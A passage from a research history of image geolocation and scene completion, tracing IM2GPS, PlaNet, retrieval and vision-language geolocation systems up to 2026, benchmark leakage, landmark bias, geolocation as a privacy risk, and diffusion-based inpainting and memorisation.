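### Using a photographer's other pictures

The largest improvement came from locating a whole series of photographs together. If someone photographs the Acropolis and then an ordinary beach two hours later, the beach is probably in Greece. Evangelos Kalogerakis, Olga Vesselova and Aaron Hertzmann did most of this work, with help from Hays and Efros.

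Hays describes how they used the six million photographs to count how often photographers moved between the 400 km regions of his evenly spread test within a given time. If a photographer took a picture on the island of Hawaii, for instance, the next one must come from the Hawaiian islands if it was taken within four hours. After four to eight hours, it could come from the western United States.

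They combined these counts with the image matches in a hidden Markov model, which represents a series of unknown states that the program can observe only indirectly. Here the states are the photographer's locations and the observations are the pictures. The probability of a route is proportional to

Π P(picture | region) × Π P(region | previous region, time elapsed)

where Π means multiplying over the whole series. A region gets a low probability if the picture looks wrong for it or if the photographer could hardly have reached it in time.

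The test used 4,117 photographs by 20 Flickr users. The program located 15% of them within 400 km when it processed each picture separately, and 58% when it also used the travel model. To see whether landmarks explained the gain, the researchers kept the image evidence only for pictures that the program had already located correctly, and relied on the travel model for the rest. Accuracy fell to 39%. When they instead discarded the evidence from the correctly located pictures and kept the rest, the program still located 27.5%.

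This result is better evidence than the original IM2GPS test that ordinary scenes contain useful clues, because many weak clues could add up across a trip. But 20 people is a small sample, and one correct guess about a holiday can locate a hundred pictures. The result also doesn't clearly support either side of the dispute, because the travel model was a better method but came from previously unused timestamps and coordinates in the same six million photographs.

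### People against the program

For comparison, Hays asked 20 people to locate 64 photographs by turning a globe on a screen. He chose the photographs by hand from a random thousand, spreading them over all the continents and leaving out those with very little geographic information. An answer within 400 km counted as correct. The participants could study half of the photographs for as long as they liked and saw the other half for a tenth of a second.

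On average, people did slightly better than the basic version of IM2GPS and far worse than the one with new descriptors and lazy learning. They were exceptionally good at recognising an ordinary scene in the American Midwest, while the program did better on a much-photographed mosaic by Gaudí. Unlimited time helped people surprisingly little, and at 400 km the difference was not statistically significant. Hays suggested that people mostly either remembered a place or didn't, though they used only about seven extra seconds per picture.

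The program's large visual memory, which Hays credited for its advantage over people, can't fully explain that advantage, because the version that narrowly lost to people and the version that easily beat them had the same six million photographs. The memory may have been necessary, but the better methods made the difference. The participants were ordinary volunteers whose scores varied widely, so we can't conclude much from the result about people who are unusually good at the task.

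### The heavy tail

Levoy had doubted that anyone could collect every scene, because so many scenes are rare. Hays reports that three prominent vision researchers raised the same objection. In his paraphrase, David Forsyth and Jitendra Malik held that the heavy tail makes brute-force methods infeasible. Antonio Torralba, who had worked on both gist and Tiny Images, questioned how much IM2GPS would improve with a larger database.

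They were referring to Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the *n*th most common item is proportional to 1/*n*ᵃ, where *a* is a constant. If *a* is 1, the thousandth most common item appears a thousandth as often as the most common one. A method that needs several examples of each item will fail on most of the list.

Hays's best reply uses word counts from the English Wikipedia. About 84% of the distinct words appear fewer than ten times, but the other 16% make up 99.1% of the text. A method that needs ten examples of a word therefore fails on most distinct words but on less than 1% of the text. Similarly, if queries follow the same distribution as the collection, rare scenes hardly affect the average score.

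This counters the claim that brute force is infeasible, but only for the average query and only if a picture is like a single word. If a picture instead combined 20 independent elements, each with a 99.1% chance of being common, the chance that all were common would be 0.991²⁰, or about 83%. About one picture in six would contain something rare. That matters little for filling in a patch of sky, but it does matter for understanding everything in the picture.

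Hays also argued that geography has no endless tail. The Earth's surface divides into 3,186 regions about 400 km across, and no new ones will appear, so he reasoned that a growing collection would eventually have enough photographs of each. But each region contains an enormous variety of scenes. In Hays's own test, IM2GPS located only 2.3% of 955 evenly spread photographs, even though they all came from regions with at least ten pictures in the database.

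For objects, Hays looked at LabelMe, a collection in which volunteers describe what they see. Of its 9,259 different descriptions, 5,390 occurred only once. He read 100 of these at random and found many typing errors ("bacony") and new names for common things ("sewer lid" for a manhole cover). Perhaps 15 were clearly new kinds of object, such as a leash or a dam. Part of the apparent heavy tail therefore comes from how people write, although 15% of 5,390 would still be about 800 rare objects. Merrielle Spain and Pietro Perona had corrected the spelling and merged the synonyms in a smaller collection of 250 images, and object frequencies still followed a power law, the pattern that Zipf's law describes.

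Hays's last reply was that the internet keeps growing. Flickr already had 13,000 pictures for "leash" and 17,000 for a demolition derby, though only about 20 for "maniple," a cloth that priests wear over the left arm. He left open the question of how scenes are distributed. The critics were probably right that no collection would cover everything, but Hays had shown that a program could be useful with far less than complete coverage.

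### How the result became a slogan

In March 2009, the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira used Scene Completion to illustrate the power of data in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They argued that fields such as language may never have theories as elegant as those of physics, and that researchers should rely on huge collections of examples instead. In their experience, a simple model with plenty of data always beat a more elaborate one with less. Most of the essay is about language, but three sentences present Scene Completion as an example of a "threshold of sufficient data". The results were poor with thousands of photographs, but the same algorithm "performed quite well" with millions.

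Pereira (2009) announced the essay on Google's research blog, quoting its description of data as "the best ally we have." The essay caused an argument. Within days, a Noisy Channel blog post with the same title, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), listed four responses, including one called "Unreasonable Hypocrisy."

The three sentences are close to what Hays and Efros reported, but nobody had measured a threshold, and the curve for IM2GPS rises gradually. "Quite well" is also generous for completions that viewers took for real photographs 37% of the time. More importantly, Halevy and colleagues compared simple models with a lot of data to elaborate models with less, but didn't ask what an elaborate model could do with a lot of data. Hays answered that question for geolocation in his thesis four months later, where better methods doubled the accuracy on the same photographs.

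"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" is more careful than the slogan it inspired. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira thought that a trillion words of text might be enough to model some tasks completely, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to extract such a model. They also spent a good part of the essay on how to represent data. Retellings tended to drop such qualifications. The third edition of Norvig's textbook with Stuart Russell, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, describes the Scene Completion algorithm as poor with ten thousand photographs and excellent once the collection passed a threshold and reached two million. An online textbook chapter, *Inpainting Using Millions of Photographs*, says the method works because a matching scene "almost always exists" among millions, although Hays and Efros listed missing matches among their main causes of failure. Hays's *Big Data* slides,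 for a computer vision course he taught in fall 2025, still list "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" alongside Scene Completion and image geolocation.

Efros soon raised a different problem with large collections. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), he and Torralba trained a classifier to guess which of 12 well-known image collections a picture came from. The classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. If the collections had all been fair samples of the visual world, it should have done little better than chance. Torralba and Efros also found that programs trained to recognise an object such as a car in one collection usually did much worse on the others. Hays and Efros took both the database and the test photographs for IM2GPS from Flickr, so they never tested it across collections in this way.

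## Trained networks, language models and web search, 2012 to 2026

Hays and Efros chose their descriptors by hand. In 2012 a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the main contest in image recognition by a wide margin, and within a few years most vision researchers had stopped designing descriptors. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to the right answer. The network learns to produce numerical summaries of each image, which can serve as descriptors. Learned descriptors are a better method that came from more data, which makes the two sides of the 2008 dispute harder to separate.

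### Choosing a cell of the globe

In *PlaNet* (2016), Google researchers Tobias Weyand, Ilya Kostrikov and James Philbin treated geolocation as a classification problem. They divided the Earth into 26,263 cells, smaller where people take more photographs, and trained a network on more than 90 million geotagged photographs to predict which cell a photograph came from. Training took two and a half months on a cluster, or about 40 years of processor time. Once trained, the network works without the photographs. It assigns each cell a probability and returns the centre of the most likely one.

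PlaNet located 37.6% of the IM2GPS test set within 200 km, compared with 15% for the 2008 system. It was also much faster, because it didn't have to compare the query with millions of photographs.

Cell size affects accuracy because the answer is always a cell's centre. Vo and colleagues tried six ways of dividing the globe, from 10 cells to 7,011. The finest division placed the most photographs within 1 km and 25 km of their true locations, but coarser ones placed more within 2,500 km. A network that picks the wrong cell for a beach out of 7,011 may still pick the right part of the world when the cells are larger.

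### Searching the photographs again

Vo and colleagues, who included Hays, suspected that PlaNet was limited because the visual world was "too complex for a deep model to memorize," whereas a database can simply store the pictures. They trained a network to choose cells, then used 512 numbers from inside it, rather than its choice, as a descriptor for each photograph. With these descriptors they searched stored photographs for nearest neighbours, as IM2GPS had in 2008.

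They also replaced the old clustering with a density, which they computed for every possible location *x*:

*f*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *N*(*x*; *x*ᵢ, σ²*I*)

The sum runs over the 100 nearest neighbours. *N* is a bell-shaped hill centred on the neighbour's location *x*ᵢ, σ sets its width, and *I* means that the width is the same in every direction. The answer is the point where the combined height of the hills is greatest. The weight *w*ᵢ is (1/descriptor distance)¹⁰, so close matches count far more than distant ones. In the earlier Norwegian fjord example, New Zealand won with 26 matches to Norway's 11. If the Norwegian matches were 20% closer in descriptor distance, each would count (1/0.8)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3 times as much, and Norway would win as long as its matches were about equally concentrated on the map.

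The best-known result is 47.7% within 200 km, ten points above PlaNet, with as little as 5% of PlaNet's training data. The 5% is slightly misleading, because it covers only the photographs that trained the network. To reach 47.7%, the program searched 28 million stored photographs. With only the original six million it reached 44.3%, which makes for a cleaner comparison with 2008:

| Method, using the same six million photographs | Within 25 km | Within 200 km |
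|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed descriptors, 2008 | 12.0% | 15.0% |
| Later hand-designed descriptors with lazy learning | 21.9% | 32.1% |
| Network choosing among 7,011 cells | 21.9% | 34.6% |
| Learned descriptor, nearest neighbour | 33.3% | 40.9% |
| Learned descriptor, density over 100 neighbours | 33.3% | 44.3% |

Better methods nearly tripled the accuracy within 200 km without any new geotagged photographs. The last three rows all use the same network, so keeping the photographs after training accounts for roughly the gap between 34.6% and 44.3%. PlaNet had about 14 times as many training photographs and a network three times the size, but it scored only three percentage points more than the smaller network that chose cells.

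The learned descriptor did use other data, however. The network had first learned to recognise objects from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures. Vo and colleagues also tested the network as it was before any training on locations, using their new Im2GPS3k test set. Its descriptor located 22.1% of the photographs within 200 km, and training on locations raised this only to 26.9%. Much of the descriptor's accuracy therefore came from training on object recognition.

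Adding more stored photographs helped only modestly. A separate set of 22 million Flickr pictures scored 42.2%, slightly below the 44.3% of the original six million, and the two sets together reached 47.7%. The original pictures made up 22.8% of the combined database but supplied 53.2% of the nearest neighbours. They came from the same collection as the test photographs and resembled them more closely, so their advantage is an example of the dataset bias that Torralba and Efros had described in 2011.

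### The systems of 2026

Im2GPS3k has since become the standard test, and it is much harder than the original 237 photographs. The method that scored 44.3% on the old set scored 26.9% on the new one.

Some recent systems still search stored photographs. GeoRanker (2025) finds candidates among more than four million Flickr pictures and ranks them with a vision-language model, a network that takes in both images and text. Other systems rely only on what their networks learned in training. *Vision-Language Reasoning for Geolocalization* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes Geo-R, a model trained to name the country, region and city before giving coordinates, with a reward that shrinks as the error grows. *X Marks the Spot* (Wei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes DIG, a model trained on 44 million Flickr photographs to generate a location directly from a picture.

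In *GeoRouter*, Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared GeoRanker, which uses search, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which guessed from the picture alone. GeoRanker was more often right within 1 km, and Gemini within 25 and 200 km. GeoRanker led again at 750 km and beyond, which is harder to explain. The researchers then trained another model that takes the photograph and both guesses and chooses between them. It beat GeoRanker by more than five points within 25 km.

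GeoSearch, by Le-Duc, Nguyen-Son and Dao (2026), in *GeoSearch*, adds the open web:

1. It finds the most and least similar photographs in a database of about five million and takes their coordinates.
2. It runs a reverse image search with Google Lens and collects text from up to five of the web pages it finds.
3. It gives this material to Gemini 2.0 Flash in four different prompts. Gemini names a place each time, and a map service turns the names into coordinates.
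4. A separate network scores how well each location fits the photograph, and the program keeps the best.
5. The program accepts that answer if a picture from the web lines up with the query at enough points, or if the score is high enough. Otherwise it uses the answer from an older system such as GeoRanker.

A general-purpose model has since done slightly better without any of this machinery. In August 2026, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with only a map service to convert place names. These are the scores on Im2GPS3k:

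| System | Source | Within 25 km | Within 200 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geo-R | Wu and colleagues | 41.53% | 58.31% |
| GeoRanker | Le-Duc and colleagues | 45.05% | 61.49% |
| DIG | Wei and colleagues | 48.6% | 60.8% |
| GeoRouter | Jia and colleagues | 50.48% | 65.73% |
| GeoSearch | Le-Duc and colleagues | 55.06% | 67.10% |
| GPT-5.5 | Jiang and colleagues | 56.52% | 69.44% |

I would not read much into the last two rows' order.

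The ranking depends heavily on the test. Jiang and colleagues collected 2,524 street photographs from check-ins on the app Foursquare. GPT-5.5 located 39.42% of these within 25 km, while Gemini 3 Flash, which had trailed it on Im2GPS3k with 51.16%, located 54.74%. Jiang and colleagues attribute GPT-5.5's lead on Im2GPS3k to the many indoor pictures in that set, which favour a model with broad knowledge. Another possibility is that training data taken from the web included some of the Im2GPS3k photographs, which have been on Flickr since 2008 or earlier.

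### When the test is too close to the data

Researchers call this problem leakage, which means that information about the test answers reaches the system before the test. Le-Duc and colleagues measured it by replacing the Flickr reference photographs with OpenStreetView-5M, a set of roadside pictures from a different site, Mapillary. GeoRanker's accuracy on Im2GPS3k fell from 18.79% to 10.08% within 1 km, and from 61.49% to 54.79% within 200 km.

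The drop is far larger on YFCC4k, another test set from Flickr. Jia and colleagues report that GeoRanker scores 32.94% within 1 km with Flickr references, while Le-Duc and colleagues measured 5.20% with Mapillary references. The two reference collections are similar in size, so the number of photographs can't explain the drop. Some of it is probably to be expected, because roadside pictures are little help in locating a museum hall or a plate of food. Even so, a retrieval score depends on the database and test set as well as the system. A system may score high within 1 km mostly because somebody had already uploaded a picture from the same spot.

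Networks that store no photographs have a similar problem. On YFCC4k, DIG's accuracy within 1 km rose from 17.5% to 30.1% when Wei and colleagues trained it on 44 million Flickr photographs instead of 4.1 million, and to 41.9% when they trained it ten times longer. On OpenStreetView-5M, where every test picture is at least 1 km from the training pictures, fewer than 0.3% of DIG's answers fell within 1 km, though 69.4% fell within 200 km. Roadside pictures are hard to place exactly, but the gap between the two 1 km results is so large that memory of particular places must explain much of it. Networks can evidently memorize more of the world than Vo, Jacobs and Hays expected in 2017.

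GeoSearch's accuracy within 1 km fell only from 23.92% to 23.56% when its reference photographs changed, which Le-Duc and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. But GeoSearch also searches the web, where many of the test photographs are presumably still public, and they describe no step that keeps a photograph's own Flickr page out of the results. An exact copy would easily pass the check that the two pictures line up. Finding the original upload is a legitimate way to locate a photograph, but it doesn't show that a program can work out the location from the pixels.

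### Misleading landmarks and private photographs

Landmarks accounted for many of IM2GPS's successes in 2008, but they can also mislead. Las Vegas has an Eiffel Tower too. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HoloGeo*, measured the pull of a landmark by masking it and checking how the model's probabilities changed:

bias intensity = log *P*(place | whole picture) − log *P*(place | landmark masked)

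Here "place" is the location that the landmark suggests on its own. If a model gives Paris a probability of 60% with the tower visible and 6% without it, the intensity is log 10, or about 2.3. A second measure is whether the landmark shifts the model's prediction away from the true location. Zhou and colleagues collected 3,000 photographs that scored high on both measures.

OpenAI's older GPT-4o located 30.53% of these photographs to within 25 km, and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B located 16.83%. Training Qwen to consider several clues in each picture raised its score by 10.4 points, to 27.27%. The same training raised its score on the ordinary Im2GPS3k photographs by 10.6 points, from 27.9% to 38.5%. The model therefore improved at geolocation generally, but there is little evidence that the training specifically made it less likely to be misled by landmarks. Zhou and colleagues used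 a larger Qwen model to select the misleading photographs, which may make the test especially hard for the smaller one.

Geolocation has also become a practical threat to privacy. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, tested 525 outdoor photographs after removing famous landmarks and anything that directly gave away the location. Their program, which used Gemini 3 Flash, located 25.71% within 1 km and 58.48% within 25 km, for about 17 cents per picture. Most of the photographs came from public research collections and only 46 were new, so the program may do somewhat worse on pictures that have never been online. Small local details mattered most for precise answers. When the researchers used another program to alter a few of these details, the share located within 1 km fell to 3.81%.

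### From copied pixels to generated ones

Image completion methods also moved from storing photographs to training networks on them. In *Context Encoders* (2016), Deepak Pathak, Philipp Krähenbühl and colleagues, including Efros, trained a network to predict a missing region from its surroundings. Such training needs no labels, since a program can blank out part of any photograph and use the original pixels as the right answer.

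A network trained only to minimise the squared difference from the original picture produces blurry results. If a missing window could belong on the left or the right, a faint average of both gives the lowest expected error. Pathak and colleagues therefore also trained a second network to distinguish real pictures from generated ones, and penalised the first network whenever the second identified its output as generated. This pushes the first network to produce one sharp answer.

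They compared their network with nearest-neighbour copying, the basis of Scene Completion, on photographs of Paris streets. The average pixel error was about 20% for copying with a hand-designed descriptor, 15% for copying with the network's own descriptor, and 9% for the generated pixels. As in geolocation, a learned descriptor improved the search, but here generating the answer worked better still. The comparison put copying at a disadvantage, because the collection held only about 15,000 photographs and pixel error is higher for a believable window in the wrong place than for a blur.

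Diffusion models later produced far more convincing results. To train one, researchers add random noise to photographs and teach a network to remove it. The finished network can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a new picture appears. In *RePaint* (2022), Andreas Lugmayr, Martin Danelljan and colleagues used such a model to fill holes without retraining it. After each step, their program combines two pictures:

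new picture = *m* × (original with noise added) + (1 − *m*) × (generated picture)

The mask *m* is 1 where the original pixels are known and 0 in the hole, so the known pixels continue to influence the generated ones. The program also repeatedly adds some noise back and removes it again, which gives it more chances to make the two parts match.

Scene Completion needed one photograph with a suitable piece in it, and the collection might have none for an unusual scene. A trained network can combine patterns from many photographs and adapt them to the light and perspective of the query. But adding a picture to a network requires more training, and tracing a generated roof to its sources is very difficult. Hays and Efros could add a photograph to their collection by storing it, and they could always identify which photograph had supplied a roof.

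Networks can also copy without anyone intending it. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. They generated 500 images from each caption and found about a hundred near-copies of training pictures. Copies were very rare, even though the researchers chose the captions most likely to produce them, but their strict definition of a copy would miss a copied detail in an otherwise new picture.

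More training data can reduce copying. In *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (2024), Zahra Kadkhodaie, Florentin Guth and colleagues trained pairs of networks on separate sets of face photographs. With small sets, each network reproduced its own training pictures. With 100,000 photographs each, the two networks generated nearly the same face from the same noise. They shared no training pictures, so neither could simply have been copying. More photographs gave Scene Completion better pieces to copy, but they led these networks to learn what faces have in common. Small pictures of faces are much more alike than photographs in general, so other subjects may need far more data.

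### What more data still adds

In 2017 Chen Sun, Abhinav Shrivastava and colleagues returned to the 2009 slogan in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*. They trained networks on 300 million images that a program had labelled, often wrongly. Accuracy on several vision tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase brought a similar gain. Tiny Images had shown much the same pattern with nearest neighbours. Larger networks gained more from the extra images than smaller ones.

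The gain from more photographs also depends on the test. When Wei and colleagues increased DIG's training set from 4.1 million to 44 million photographs, with the same number of training steps, accuracy within 25 km rose by 3.8 points on Im2GPS3k and by 15.9 points on YFCC4k. The extra photographs came from the large Flickr collection that also supplied YFCC4k. Training ten times longer on the same 44 million photographs added another 3.2 points on Im2GPS3k, almost as much as the larger training set had.

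Xiao Wang, Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) went much further in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, training models on 100 billion pairs of images and text. Performance levelled off on many common tests, which mostly reflect Western subjects, but kept improving more clearly on tests of cultural diversity and for languages with little text online. These are the rare cases that Levoy had in mind in 2008. Filtering the data for quality, which usually raises scores on the common tests, could remove some of this diversity.
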